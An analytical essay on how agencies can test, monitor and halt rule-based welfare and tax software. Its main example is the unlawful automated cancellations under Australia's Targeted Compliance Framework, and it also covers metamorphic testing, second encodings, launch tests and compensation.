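Even a few test cases can reveal that a program omits a provision of the law. Tizpaz-Niari, Darian and colleagues (2022), in *Metamorphic Testing and Debugging of Tax Preparation Software*, describe how the US National Taxpayer Advocate tested free tax programs for 2005 with four invented taxpayers. Some of these taxpayers qualified for special relief as victims of Hurricane Katrina, but several programs had no questions about it.

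The method fails when the lawyer overlooks a provision or misreads it in the same way as the analyst. The lawyer should therefore start from the traceability list, which names every provision, and should not see the business rules until the cases are finished.

### Why a lawyer on the team is not enough

An agency might try to avoid these problems by having lawyers and programmers build the software together. Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024), in *Code-ifying the Law*, studied 15 small teams of computer scientists, six of which included a law student. Each team built a tool to tell people whether bankruptcy would cancel their debts. Under the statute, bankruptcy does not cancel certain fraud debts, child support and similar payments, or some education debts, and courts consider each debt separately.

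Only two of the 15 tools handled this correctly, one from a mixed team and one from a pair of programmers. Some tools stopped asking questions once a user reported owing child support, so someone who also had a student loan received no advice about it. Other teams thought a person could escape a fraud debt by enrolling in school.

Three kinds of debt make only eight combinations, and Escher and colleagues exposed the errors with test cases in which a person had more than one kind. All the teams had tested their tools too, but in half of the mixed teams the law student took no part in the testing. In another mixed team, the programmer ran into an error, tried slightly different inputs and said the tool worked, and the law student accepted this.

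The law students also introduced errors. Bankruptcy can cancel an education debt if repaying it would cause "undue hardship", and most US courts ask, among other things, whether the person could maintain a "minimal" standard of living. Five of the six mixed teams made the courts' tests stricter because the law students believed software needed clear-cut rules. Many of them used the federal poverty line, although courts have cancelled the loans of people above it. If the same student had written the test cases, the stricter standard would have passed.

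Afterwards, 15 of the 19 computer scientists were willing to let court clerks use their tool to decide real cases, but none of the six law students were. This suggests that builders' confidence in a system is poor evidence that it works.

These teams were inexperienced and finished in under five hours, which resembles a hackathon more than a government project. Six mixed teams are also too few to show that lawyers make no difference. In the successful mixed team, the law student learned how the code worked and both partners kept returning to what the statute meant, which suggests that these habits help. In an agency, the lawyer should at least personally run the cases through the finished software.

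### Two teams that encode the same statute

An agency can also have two teams encode the statute independently and compare their versions before launch, when it still has time to investigate every difference. Both teams may misread the statute in the same way, and the comparison would not reveal that error.

The copyright experiment mentioned earlier shows how much two encodings of the same law can differ. *Converting copyright legislation into machine-executable code* (Witt, Huggins and colleagues, 2021) and *Encoding legislation* (Witt and colleagues, 2023) describe how three legally trained research assistants separately encoded parts of Australia's Copyright Act. Each had up to seven and a half hours a week for two weeks. Before the second week, they met for two hours to agree on key terms for their code. The researchers then measured how much code each pair of assistants had in common,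 both as written and after tidying up differences in naming and grammar.

| Average overlap between two coders | Week 1 | Week 2, after the meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Terms, as written | 4% | 58% |
| Terms, after tidying | 40% | 85% |
| Rules, as written | 0% | 1% |
| Rules, after tidying | 17% | 39% |

The meeting probably helped, but the coders worked on different sections each week, so practice or easier sections may explain part of the rise. The figures also measure how similarly the coders worded the rules, rather than whether their programs reach the same results. One coder might write "if A or B, then C" as a single rule and another might split it in two, and the programs would still decide every case alike. Other differences could affect results. One coder treated "research or study" as a single purpose while another separated the two, and an Australian court has considered them separately.

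An agency should therefore compare the programs' decisions rather than their code. A solver is better for this than random test cases because it can search for facts on which the two programs disagree. Bae cites a 2026 study by Vernie and Grabmair that used this method on language models' encodings of EU law. If one heating program contained rule 6 and the other did not, a solver would quickly return the case of a pensioner in a care home who pays for heating.

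### Comparison with past decisions

An agency that has been deciding cases by hand can test its new program on closed files. Bae made a similar comparison using 10,901 yearly disclosures by 1,677 listed Korean companies from 2015 to 2023. Bae's encoding agreed with 83 to 86 percent of the disclosures for 2015 to 2017 when it left out a transitional provision from a 2014 amendment. The provision, printed after the main text of the decree, let companies that had outgrown the new limits keep their old status until March 2018. Including it raised agreement to between 89 and 90 percent. A comparison like this can point to a provision that the programmers missed.

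It can also provide evidence about an unclear rule. The same amendment did not make clear whether these companies then received three more years of grace. The two readings gave different answers in 189 cases, and the companies' disclosures matched Bae's reading in 130 of them and the other reading in 59. This shows how companies applied the rule, but a court could still read it differently. The result also depended on accurate data. An audit found that about 2 percent of the statuses Bae had extracted from the documents were wrong, and the split had been close before Bae corrected them.

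Bae examined a sample of 60 of the remaining disagreements. About a third seemed to stem from ownership rules that the encoding left out, and about a quarter from grace periods that companies had used before the data began. An agency can sort its own disagreements in the same way, by whether the program was wrong, the official was wrong, the file lacked a fact or the law required a judgement.

When a law calls for judgement, a program may be unable to match every decision made under it. Bae also looked at German hospitals that performed fewer operations of a certain type than the law normally requires. Over four years, the share that insurers allowed to continue rose from 34 to 64 percent, as insurers changed how they applied a standard that requires judgement. A program that only counted operations could not have reproduced those decisions.

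The main danger of testing code against past decisions is that those decisions contain mistakes. A program that exactly matched Michigan's fraud findings would have repeated tens of thousands of false accusations. A new benefit has no past decisions to test against.

### Changing one fact at a time

A metamorphic test changes a fact, runs the program again and checks that the two results compare as they should. This can be possible even when nobody knows the right answer for a particular person. For example, raising someone's income should not raise an income-tested benefit unless the law provides for it, as it does with the American earned income tax credit, which at first grows with earnings.

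Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues worked with tax experts to write 16 such relations for OpenTaxSolver, a free American tax program, and tested them on tens of thousands of random taxpayers. They found no failures in the versions for 2018 and 2019, but seven relations failed for 2020 and six for 2021. In 2020, for example, a married couple filing together with an income above $56,844 couldn't receive the earned income credit. Claiming it should not have changed the result, but it did in all of roughly 18,000 tests. The developers had apparently not updated the program for the new income limit.

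The search found four of the seven failures for 2020 in a fraction of a second, and the slowest took 70 seconds. But each relation is an interpretation of the law and must specify the date it applies to. In 2020, married people who filed separately could not get the credit, and the program wrongly gave it to them. The law allowed it a year later, so the program passed the updated test even though no one had fixed it.

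A relation can also be too weak. *An LLM Agentic Approach for Legal-Critical Software* (2025) gives the example of a program that wrongly taxes everyone at the same rate. Suppose the law charges 10 percent on the first $20,000 and 20 percent on the rest.

| Income | Correct tax | Tax at a flat 10 percent |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| $20,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| $30,000 | $4,000 | $3,000 |

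A faulty tax program can still charge more tax on a higher income, just as a correct one does, so it passes a test that compares only two people. A test that compares three people, each earning $10,000 more than the last, catches the error, because the third person's extra $10,000 should add more tax than the second person's.

The heating grant has the same problem. "Paying for your own heating never makes you lose the grant" holds even if the code omits rule 6, because paying then has no effect. A stronger relation requires that paying for heating change a refusal into a grant for a care home resident who meets the other conditions. This relation catches the omission, but only someone who had noticed rule 6 would think of writing it. The tax researchers use language models to find relations in legal documents, which could save a lot of work, though a model may misread a provision.

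The method is strongest where a relation follows from the basic design of a benefit. If a tester moves some of a person's earnings from the weeks before a claim to the weeks on benefit, the calculated overpayment should change even though the annual total doesn't. Robodebt's averaging would have failed that test without anyone having to calculate a correct debt.

### Proving a property for every case

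A formal proof covers every possible case, not only those that someone tests. An analyst writes a property as a formula, for example that no claim is refused while a fact that could change the answer is missing. A solver then searches for facts that would violate the property, and either finds an example or shows that none exists.

For small sets of rules, testing every case works just as well. Rules 1, 5 and 6 involve three conditions that can each be true, false or unknown, so a computer can run all 27 combinations. Dates and amounts have too many possible values for this. Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues used random tests because they could not, in general, search exhaustively for violations of their relations. Benefit rules are easier to analyse than most software because, as *CUTECat* points out, they normally contain no loops.

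The CUTECat tool is a compromise between tests and proofs. It runs the program on one case, records which conditions the case met, and uses a solver to find facts that would send the next case down a different path. On the Catala version of French housing benefit, it generated 186,390 cases in less than seven hours of computing time. It can find crashes and places where the rules give no answer or conflicting ones, but it can't determine whether an ordinary-looking amount is correct. At five minutes per case, a lawyer would need almost ten years to check them all.

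Proofs are most useful for properties that don't depend on a disputed reading of the law. An agency can prove that software never refuses a late claim before an official has considered the excuse, or that every combination of facts leads to exactly one result. But to prove that the program pays everyone who is entitled and nobody else, someone must first write the entitlement rules as a formula, which amounts to encoding the statute again.

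### A trial run with no consequences

The methods so far use facts that somebody has already organized. In a trial run, the software processes real claims as they arrive, but its decisions go only into a log. Officials decide the claims as before, without seeing the software's decisions, which they might otherwise copy.

A trial run can reveal that paper forms wait three days for scanning, that two databases list different addresses for the same people, or that the software sends officials more cases than they can review. Testers can also use the trial to check the safe state, which may not work when needed if nobody has tried it. They can disconnect a data feed, delete records or enter two conflicting dates of birth, then see whether the software holds the case and keeps paying, as the designers intended.

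The trial has to last long enough to include unusual cases. If the heating agency ends its trial on 30 September, it will not see any late claims. The trial also can't show how people would respond to the software's letters, because none are sent. The agency can test the letters separately by asking a group of pensioners to read them and explain what they would do next.

When the software and the official agree, both may be following the same faulty manual. Reviewers should therefore check some matching decisions against the statute, particularly those that would leave someone worse off.

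### How many cases are enough

Suppose a benefit has 600,000 recipients, and reviewers check the software's decisions on 3,000 of them, chosen at random, without finding an error. If the true error rate is p, the chance of finding none is

(1 − p)^3,000,

which falls to 5 percent when p is about 0.1 percent. The agency can therefore be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 0.1 percent. In general, with no errors in n cases, the upper limit is roughly 3/n. An error rate of 0.1 percent sounds excellent, but it still allows 600 wrong decisions.

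Those 600 could be everyone in one small group. If a rule affects one person in 1,000, the chance that a random sample of 1,000 contains nobody from the group is

0.999^1,000 ≈ 0.37.

More than a third of the time, the reviewers would learn nothing about that rule. Even a sample of 3,000 would contain only about three people the rule affects.

Drawing cases by legal situation, such as "lives in a care home and pays for heating", is much more efficient. If the code is wrong for everyone in a situation, a single case will reveal the error. If it is wrong for one person in ten, 30 cases will miss the error only about 4 percent of the time (0.9^30). An agency could cover 40 situations with 1,200 cases, fewer than half as many as in the random sample. It would still need some random cases to estimate the overall error rate and find situations missing from its list.

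Some errors are rare even within a given situation. One of the relations for OpenTaxSolver failed in 15 of about 36,000 tests for 2020, or one in 2,400, so 30 random cases would almost certainly have missed the failure. Reviewers should add cases on both sides of every threshold and for each combination of exceptions, because errors tend to occur there.

### A launch test

If the law allows software to make adverse decisions by itself, the agency should have to show the following before the software makes any.

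| What the agency must show | Who checks | What blocks automatic adverse decisions |
|---|---|---|
| The software gives the right answer in worked cases for every provision | A lawyer who did not write the business rules | A provision without cases, or any wrongful adverse result |
| A second encoding leads to the same decisions | A separate team working from the statute | A difference that nobody with legal authority has resolved |
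| The chosen properties and relations hold | Testers, using a list approved by the legal branch | Any counterexample |
| The safe state works | Operations staff, during the trial run | A missing or conflicting fact that leads to an adverse decision |
| Few proposed adverse decisions are wrong, for each rule and each group it treats differently | Reviewers who read the statute and the original documents | An upper limit on the error rate that exceeds the agency's threshold |

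The last row uses the threshold from the agency's choice of safe state. In the earlier example of a tenant without savings, the agency should hold a cancellation if the chance that it is wrong exceeds 10 percent. To be 95 percent confident that a rule's error rate is below that level, reviewers need to check at least 29 cancellations proposed under the rule and find none wrong. If they find one wrong, they need to check at least 46 in total and find no others. If a rule produces too few proposals during the trial, officials keep deciding those cases. The threshold applies only to unidentified errors, so once reviewers know that the code treats a group wrongly, the agency has to correct it, however small the group.

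Someone outside the project should have the final decision on whether to launch, because programmers may be overconfident and managers may have promised a launch date. The agency should also publish the test cases and results along with its code and interpretation record.

An agency could object that it has never tested its officials this strictly, and that the test could block software that makes fewer mistakes than they do. In the trial run, reviewers can compare the two fairly by checking both sets of decisions against the statute. They should compare the results group by group, because software that halves total errors may still refuse every care home resident who pays for heating, while officials would have refused only a few.

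An agency can still use software that fails the launch test for one-sided automation, provided that reviewers have checked a sample of its approvals.

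## Keeping the system lawful after launch, and stopping it when it is wrong

Software that passes every test before launch can become unlawful even if its code stays the same, because lawmakers can change the statute it applies. This happened in Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework, which penalises people on unemployment payments who miss appointments, job searches or other compulsory tasks. The responsible department took 17 months to learn of the error, almost 10 more to stop it, and another 11 to contact the people harmed.

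The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) sets the framework's policy and runs its software. Services Australia pays the benefits and decides on the heavier penalties, and private companies called providers supervise most of the job seekers. When someone misses a task without a valid reason, the provider records a demerit. A person who collects five demerits in six months enters the "Penalty Zone" if Services Australia considers them capable of meeting their requirements. In that zone, a person loses one week's payment for the first failure and two weeks' payment for the second. After the third, their payment is cancelled, and they must go four weeks without it and reapply.

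### When "must" became "may"

Until April 2022, section 42AF(2) of the Social Security (Administration) Act said that the agency "must" penalise someone who persistently failed to meet their obligations and had no reasonable excuse. An official judged the excuse and recorded the result, and the software did the rest. Leaving aside the smaller penalties, the rule was:

```
if persistent_failures and not reasonable_excuse:
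    cancel_payment()
```

An amendment that took effect on 8 April 2022 replaced "must" with "may". An official who finds no reasonable excuse now also has to decide whether cancellation is the right response. It might not be if, for example, the person missed a morning appointment but turned up later the same day. The code should have become:

```
if persistent_failures and not reasonable_excuse:
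    if official_decision == "cancel":
        cancel_payment()
    elif official_decision == "do not cancel":
        keep_paying()
    else:                        # nobody has decided yet
        keep_paying()
        refer_to_official()
```

Nobody changed the software, so it went on cancelling payments as soon as an official recorded that there was no reasonable excuse. The officials did not consider the new question either. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) found the cancellations unlawful. They affected 964 people before DEWR paused them on 4 July 2024.

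A single test case would have exposed the error:

| Facts | Right result from 8 April 2022 | What the software did |
|---|---|---|
| Third failure in the Penalty Zone, no reasonable excuse, no decision yet on whether to cancel | Keep paying and send the case to an official | Cancelled the payment |

### Why nobody changed the software

DEWR told the Commonwealth Ombudsman that the amendment was meant "to better reflect existing practice and procedures", so it neither planned nor made any changes. Officials were already restoring some payments soon after cancelling them, when the person gave a good excuse, and the new wording was supposed to support this. The explanatory memorandum, which the government publishes with a bill, partly supports DEWR's account, because it reflects the intention to leave processes alone. But it also describes a power not to cancel a payment whenever a penalty is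 "not the appropriate response".

The account explains the mistake but does not make the cancellations lawful. Parliament enacted a broad discretion, whatever DEWR intended when it asked for one. As with Robodebt, the software matched the department's intention but not the law.

DEWR's policy staff knew that the software cancelled payments automatically and assumed that the department's lawyers knew this too. The lawyers understood that the new wording did not support automatic cancellation and assumed that the policy staff realised this. Together they knew enough to see the problem, but neither group checked its assumption with the other.

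Services Australia came close to finding the problem when it saw a draft of the bill in April 2021. It asked for more detail about the removal of "must" and said a meeting was "critically important". The agencies met four days later. DEWR then wrote that the bill would support existing processes without changing them, and Services Australia raised no further concerns. Services Australia could not show the Ombudsman any record of how it had worked out the effect on automatic cancellations.

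Routine checks did not help. DEWR tested each software release against its business rules, and Services Australia's quality checkers looked for decisions that the law did not support. But both agencies assumed that the automation itself was lawful.

### Making approval lapse when the law changes

Agencies usually test software when somebody modifies it, but nobody had modified the software in April 2022. A change in the law therefore has to trigger tests too. If an agency has linked its code to the law, it can list every rule, form, letter and manual page that depends on section 42AF(2) as soon as a bill proposes to amend that section. A lawyer can then write test cases from the new text, and the team can run them on the existing software. If every case passes, someone has to check whether the software needs no change or the tests missed a change it does need.

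This still depends on people remembering to do it. The closed circuit principle from railway signalling suggests a safer design, in which software may make adverse decisions only while it can continuously confirm that it has permission. Each rule that can harm someone would record the version of the legal provision for which a lawyer approved it. Before applying the rule, the software would compare that version with the official register of legislation. If an amendment had taken effect and the versions no longer matched, the system would keep paying and refer cases to officials until a lawyer approved the rule again. This check would have stopped automatic cancellations on 8 April 2022, even though everyone involved believed that nothing had changed.

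Trivial amendments would also cancel approvals, but a lawyer could renew those in the weeks before the new text took effect. The check would miss a court ruling, or a change to a definition in another act, so approvals should also expire after a fixed period such as a year. A lawyer who shared DEWR's view of the amendment might have renewed the approval without much thought. To prevent that, the agency could require each renewal to include the results of new test cases.

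The agencies chose a lighter remedy. In *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*, the department's secretary, Simon Duggan, says they have agreed on a protocol for who does what when legislation changes. Such a protocol would probably have brought the lawyers and policy staff together in 2021, but it works only if people remember to follow it.

### Defects in code that worked as designed

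DEWR also commissioned the consulting firm Deloitte to examine the software. Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework Statement of Assurance* (2025) covers three incidents that the department had called "IT defects". Deloitte reissued the document on 26 September 2025 to correct errors in its citations and reference list, and says the corrections did not affect its findings.

| Incident | What the software did | People affected | Cause according to Deloitte |
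|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Kept people in the Penalty Zone too long, so that some received penalties they should not have | 1,165 | Latent design flaw |
| February 2024 | Failed to release people from the Penalty Zone after staff removed a demerit | 73 | A mistake made while fixing the first incident |
| May 2024 | Moved people into the Penalty Zone before anyone had finished assessing whether they could meet their requirements | 88 | Latent design flaw |

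In two of the three incidents, the code did what its designers had specified in 2018, but they had not translated the policy properly. Deloitte says this discovery made it more confident in the system's technical stability and less confident in the rules. When such a fault is called an IT defect, people look for it in the code instead of in the rules.

The February 2024 incident shows the danger of repairing software that nobody fully understands. Programmers had often written fixes directly into the code instead of changing the rules in the rules engine. Over the years, this produced thousands of lines of duplicate and conflicting code. DEWR also had no documented links from the statute through its policies and business rules to the code, so nobody could easily tell what else a fix would affect.

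Deloitte advised the department to make only essential changes and to have policy, legal and technical staff assess each one. It also recommended extensive regression testing (rerunning old test cases to check that a change has not broken anything else), keeping the last working version to return to, and monitoring affected cases closely after each change. This is sound advice for mistakes like the one in February 2024. But returning to an earlier version does not help when the error is legal, because every version from before April 2022 would also have cancelled payments without a decision on whether to cancel them.

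Deloitte describes the two faults behind the first and largest incident as undetected until July 2023, but the Ombudsman's timeline shows that DEWR's IT staff found one of them in April 2020. DEWR did not release a fix until August 2023. An error log is of little use unless somebody who understands the penalties reads it and checks how each error is harming people.

Deloitte calculated an error rate of less than 0.01 percent, compared with 5 to 6.5 percent for people processing data by hand, and concluded that the errors did not justify suspending the whole framework. It got this figure by dividing the 1,326 people affected over five years by a caseload of more than 640,000 a month. Most of those cases involved no cancellation. The calculation also leaves out the section 42AF(2) cases, because Deloitte did not assess whether decisions were lawful. The software cancelled 985 payments under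 that provision after the amendment, all of them unlawfully. This is another reason to estimate errors separately for each rule, as a share of the adverse decisions made under it.

### Alarms that could have caught the errors

Outside lawyers discovered the section 42AF(2) problem in September 2023 while advising DEWR on something else. Better monitoring, though not of the most obvious kind, could have found it much sooner.

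The obvious kind is an alarm that goes off when a rule suddenly produces more adverse decisions. Suppose a rule normally leads to about 100 cancellations a week. If the cases are independent, the standard deviation is about 10 (the square root of 100), so chance alone will rarely push the number above 130. If it reaches 180 in the week after a software release, the agency should stop and investigate. Such an alarm would catch many coding errors, but it would not have gone off in April 2022, because the software was doing the same thing it had done the month before.

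The lack of any change was a warning sign, because when officials gain discretion, some people should benefit from it. DEWR later recommended compensation for 651 of the 964 people, and its policy was to compensate only those who would have kept their payments if an official had used the discretion properly. If officials spared two people in three, the chance of ten cancellations in a row would be (1/3)^10, or about 1 in 59,000. DEWR's reviewers may have been more generous than officials would have been at the time. But even if only one person in ten deserved to keep the payment, the chance of 30 cancellations in a row would be about 4 percent.

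The software cancelled about 36 payments a month under this provision, so an alarm that simply counted how often officials decided not to cancel could have gone off within the first month. For any provision that gives officials a choice, a long run of identical outcomes suggests that nobody is making that choice.

Decisions that officials overturn are another signal. Between April 2022 and July 2024, Services Australia investigated 18,170 reports from providers that someone in the Penalty Zone had failed to meet an obligation. It rejected 27 percent of them after talking to the person, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025). Officials investigated these reports without waiting for people to appeal, so this figure is probably more representative than Michigan's success rate on appeals.

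The reasons for overturning a decision show where to look for the fault. Illness was the reason in about a fifth of the rejected reports, which suggests that providers were not asking about health or not recording the answers. In another fifth, the person had been confused about what to do, which points to unclear letters and instructions. In 7 percent, there had been no failure, so the provider's records were wrong.

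The Commonwealth Ombudsman could not establish how DEWR used its data on overturned decisions. The department first said it had an app that raised alerts when, for example, a provider's demerits suddenly increased. It later said the app was unfinished.

These errors cost people money even when officials corrected them. When a provider reports a failure by someone in the Penalty Zone, that person's payment stops immediately, before Services Australia has considered any excuse. Other job seekers get five business days to respond before their payments stop. The Ombudsman recommended giving people in the Penalty Zone the same five days, but Services Australia did not accept the recommendation, saying the policy was DEWR's to decide.

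A reviewer who believed the law still required cancellation would have upheld every unlawful cancellation, so a low rate of overturned decisions would not have proved that the system was working. Each month, a lawyer should therefore check a few adverse decisions under each rule against the current statute, without relying on the manual. Checking a single cancellation under section 42AF(2) this way would have revealed the error.

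### Limiting the damage before anyone notices

Limiting how many adverse decisions can take effect under a rule each week can contain the damage until an alarm goes off. If the limit is L decisions a week and an error goes unnoticed for T weeks, it can harm at most L × T people. The framework's highest-volume cancellations affected more than 80,000 payments in one year, or about 1,500 a week, according to *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (The Antipoverty Centre, 2026). At that rate, an error that spoiled every decision for six weeks could affect around 9,000 people. With a limit of 200 a week, it would affect at most 1,200.

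Cases above the limit would stay in payment until their turn came. The agency could raise the limit as evidence built up that the rule was working, and lower it after each software release. The limit would cost money, because some people would receive payments for longer than the law allows. It would also do little about slow errors. At eight or nine cancellations a week, the section 42AF(2) error would have stayed below any practical limit.

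### From the first warning to the pause

After the outside lawyers raised the problem in September 2023, DEWR took almost six weeks to ask formally for advice. It received a draft in March 2024 and paused the cancellations in July. At the average rate, the software cancelled roughly 350 payments in the meantime. The Commonwealth Ombudsman was unsure whether DEWR should have paused in September, but found that the department should have acted well before July once it had the draft. To the Ombudsman, the department appeared to have chosen to leave the risk with job seekers.

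Applying the rule for choosing a safe state gives a firmer answer about September. DEWR eventually recommended about $1,440 per person in compensation, mostly for the lost payments, so wrongly continuing a payment would have cost roughly that much. For someone with no savings, losing a month's income can easily do nine times as much harm as that cost. If so, the department should have paused as soon as it saw more than a 10 percent chance that the lawyers were right. Even if the lawyers had been wrong, ten months of unnecessary payments would have cost only about $500,000.

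An agency can avoid this kind of delay by deciding in advance what will trigger a pause. For instance, it could stop the software from making a type of adverse decision whenever a lawyer warns in writing that such decisions may be unlawful, until someone resolves the question. The lawyers can then take as long as they need without the delay harming the people whose payments are at stake.

DEWR made no announcement when it paused the cancellations, and did not brief the Ombudsman until late November. In February 2025, seven months after cancellation had become impossible, Services Australia was still sending letters warning that the next failure could lead to it. The department did not update its guidelines for providers until June. A plan for stopping the software therefore has to cover letters and guidelines too, since a threat of cancellation can frighten people even if nobody can carry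 it out.

### A pause that failed to stop the software

On 24 September 2024, DEWR paused a second power, which lets the agency cancel a suspended payment under section 42AM if the person does not meet a "reconnection requirement", such as attending a new appointment, within four weeks. The software was counting the four weeks from the wrong notice, so people got two days too few.

The department said it had immediately taken steps to stop these cancellations, but 45 more people lost their payments. It told Deloitte that errors in its internal processes had caused the problem, and that it had added daily manual checks. Deloitte's first urgent recommendation was to block DEWR's software from sending cancellations to Services Australia's computers while a power was paused. In December 2025, the Ombudsman reported that DEWR was still maintaining the earlier pause, on section 42AF(2), by hand.

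The recommended block would work better than changing the rules, because every cancellation has to reach the payment system, wherever it starts. To stop cancellations by changing the rules, programmers have to find and disable every piece of code that can produce one. If there are ten such pieces, and the programmers have an independent 95 percent chance of disabling each one correctly, their chance of getting all ten right is 0.95^10, or about 60 percent. A block at the entrance to the payment system only has to recognise a cancellation and the legal power behind it, regardless of which code produced the cancellation or why.

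The block also has to be independent of the rule engine. If the two share code, a database or a release schedule, the fault that produces wrong decisions may also disable the block. The block should hold back only adverse decisions, because shutting down the whole system would stop everyone's payments and do far more harm than most of the errors it could prevent.

Like the lawyer's approval, the block should need a positive signal to let a decision through. It would pass cancellations under section 42AM only while a current authorisation for that power was on file, and authorisations would expire unless someone renewed them. If the block failed, people would keep receiving payments and the cancellations would wait. The block would also stop decisions already in the queue when the pause began.

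Staff should test the block before launch and at regular intervals afterwards. They can create a fictitious recipient, withdraw the authorisation, send a cancellation and check that the next payment still goes out. During a real pause, they should check the payment records every day for cancellations. Even one means that the block has failed, and staff can then restore that person's payment before the next payday.

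Someone also needs the authority to use the block. The agency could name several officials, including one outside the program, and let any one of them order a stop. Restarting should be harder and should require the software to pass the launch test again. The law may complicate a stop, because an official who "must" cancel a payment has less room to pause than one who "may". Lawmakers could solve this by giving agency heads a temporary power to hold adverse decisions when they suspect the software is applying the law wrongly.

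Officials then have to decide how much to stop. Deloitte opposed suspending the whole framework partly because DEWR has a legal duty to run it. The department paused a few powers one at a time. The Antipoverty Centre and four other organisations object that automated systems and providers could still suspend payments throughout. A suspension is easier to reverse than a cancellation, but until it is reversed, the person is just as unable to buy food. When suspensions and cancellations rely on the same software and provider reports, officials who doubt one should immediately check the other.

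### Paying people back

DEWR first wrote to the people affected by the section 42AF(2) cancellations on 5 June 2025, up to three years after they had lost their payments. It reviewed each case under a general government scheme for losses caused by defective administration. The Commonwealth Ombudsman reports the results as of 1 December 2025:

| Step | People |
|---|---|
| Lost a payment unlawfully | 964 |
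| Recommended for compensation from DEWR's own records at first review | 603 |
| Asked for more information | 361 |
| Replied with information | 54 |
| Recommended for compensation after replying | 37 |
| Recommended after DEWR looked at its records again | 11 |
| Paid so far | 604 |

Only 15 percent of the people DEWR asked for information replied, but DEWR recommended compensation for more than two-thirds of those who did. If the others had equally good cases, around 200 people missed out on compensation because they didn't answer a letter. The true number may be lower, since people with strong cases are probably more likely to reply.

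The Ombudsman found DEWR's approach neither fair nor reasonable. It left people to find old records to correct the government's mistake. Anyone who had borrowed money or paid late fees had to make a second claim, and nobody had done so by December. DEWR's first letter did not tell people when or why the cancellation had happened, and the letter approving compensation did not state the amount.

DEWR reasoned that the scheme requires it to look at each person's actual loss, and that some people would have lost their payments even if an official had considered the matter properly. But nobody can now know what an official would have decided in 2022, and the agency that failed to make the decision should bear that uncertainty. Paying the remaining 313 people the average amount would have cost about $450,000, partly offset by what DEWR would have saved by not reviewing their cases.

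A better repair would start by restoring any payment that is still cancelled as soon as the agency finds the error. The agency should then pay for the missed weeks without waiting for a claim, since it knows the person's rate and the dates. It could add a fixed sum for stress and ordinary expenses, and require individual claims only for larger losses such as an eviction.

Finding everyone affected can be harder than it was under section 42AF(2), where every cancellation in the period was unlawful. If an error affects only some cases, the agency has to run the corrected rules on old files, so it needs to have kept the facts and the version of the rules behind each decision. It should also recalculate each affected person's history from the first mistake onwards, because one wrong demerit can put someone in the Penalty Zone, where later penalties will look correct when examined on their own.

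Estimates of how many people the framework's other errors affected vary widely. The Australian Council of Social Service (ACOSS 2025) estimated that the failures DEWR disclosed in March 2025 affected over 10,000 people. Economic Justice Australia, whose member centres provide legal help with social security, estimates that around 310,000 people had payments cancelled illegally.

The government has now funded compensation for the wider group. DEWR is using its data to identify people likely to be eligible, and in October 2026 it began inviting them in batches to submit claims. Anyone else may also apply. Inviting claims is more active than waiting for complaints, which the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Government agencies unfair and unreasonable in administering financial remedies* (2026) found to be a common failing among the four agencies it investigated, including Services Australia. But people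 still have to claim, and the earlier letters suggest that most may not.

Individual checks are easier to justify for this group, because some people who did not reconnect had probably found work and lost nothing. The agency could look for earnings in payroll records for the relevant fortnights and pay automatically where it finds none.

### The restart in October 2026

DEWR brought back two of the paused powers on 26 October 2026. Duggan and the department's website give the position as follows:

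| Power | Paused | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel for not reconnecting within four weeks (section 42AM) | 24 September 2024 | Resumed |
| Suspend for refusing suitable work (section 42AG(1)(a)) | Before August 2026 | Resumed |
| Cancel for persistent failures (section 42AF(2)(d)) | 4 July 2024 | Still paused |
| Reduce payments for persistent failures (section 42AF(2)(c)) | 6 March 2025 | Still paused |
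| Cancel for losing a job through one's own conduct (section 42AH) | 5 March 2025 | Still paused |
| Cancel for refusing suitable work (section 42AG(1)(b)) | Before August 2026 | Still paused |

In August, Duggan made the restart conditional on system testing, software changes, better guidance for decision-makers and additional safeguards. The department has published "journey maps" that show job seekers what happens after events such as a missed appointment. It says it is testing and documenting every process that might affect someone's payment.

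The five organisations in the joint statement, all members of DEWR's own reference group on the framework, said the department had not shown how it had fixed the unlawful decisions and had not answered most of their questions. They also pointed out that callers to its customer service line routinely wait more than three hours, which matters when someone has four weeks to reconnect. The Antipoverty Centre (2026) separately warned in *Today harsh Centrelink penalties return* that the resumed cancellations could happen without human oversight.

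DEWR could answer much of this by publishing its test cases and results. Software can reliably count the four weeks if it starts from the right notice, but outsiders need to know who judges whether someone had a valid reason for not reconnecting, and when. This is important because DEWR has restarted the cancellations that affect the most people. There are 80,000 of them a year, about 180 times as many as there were under section 42AF(2).

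The restart also came before the Digital Protections Framework was in place. Parliament told the department's secretary in 2022 to make this set of binding safeguards, which must cover natural justice, human rights, transparency, freedom from bias, privacy and accessibility. DEWR postponed the framework after the Robodebt inquiry so that it would be consistent with the government's wider plans for automation. The Ombudsman replied that the department could have made the framework and revised it later. DEWR consulted the public on a draft in September 2026 and is considering the responses. ACOSS objected to bringing back penalties before the framework was in place.

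The remaining powers should return in early 2027, with officials making key decisions where the law requires it. The Point (2026) reports that the government set aside $44 million in its December 2025 budget update to fix the framework's known problems, mostly for human decision-makers. Section 42AF(2) cancellations should be easy to staff. At the earlier rate of 36 a month, one official could spend an hour on each and finish a month's cancellations in a week.
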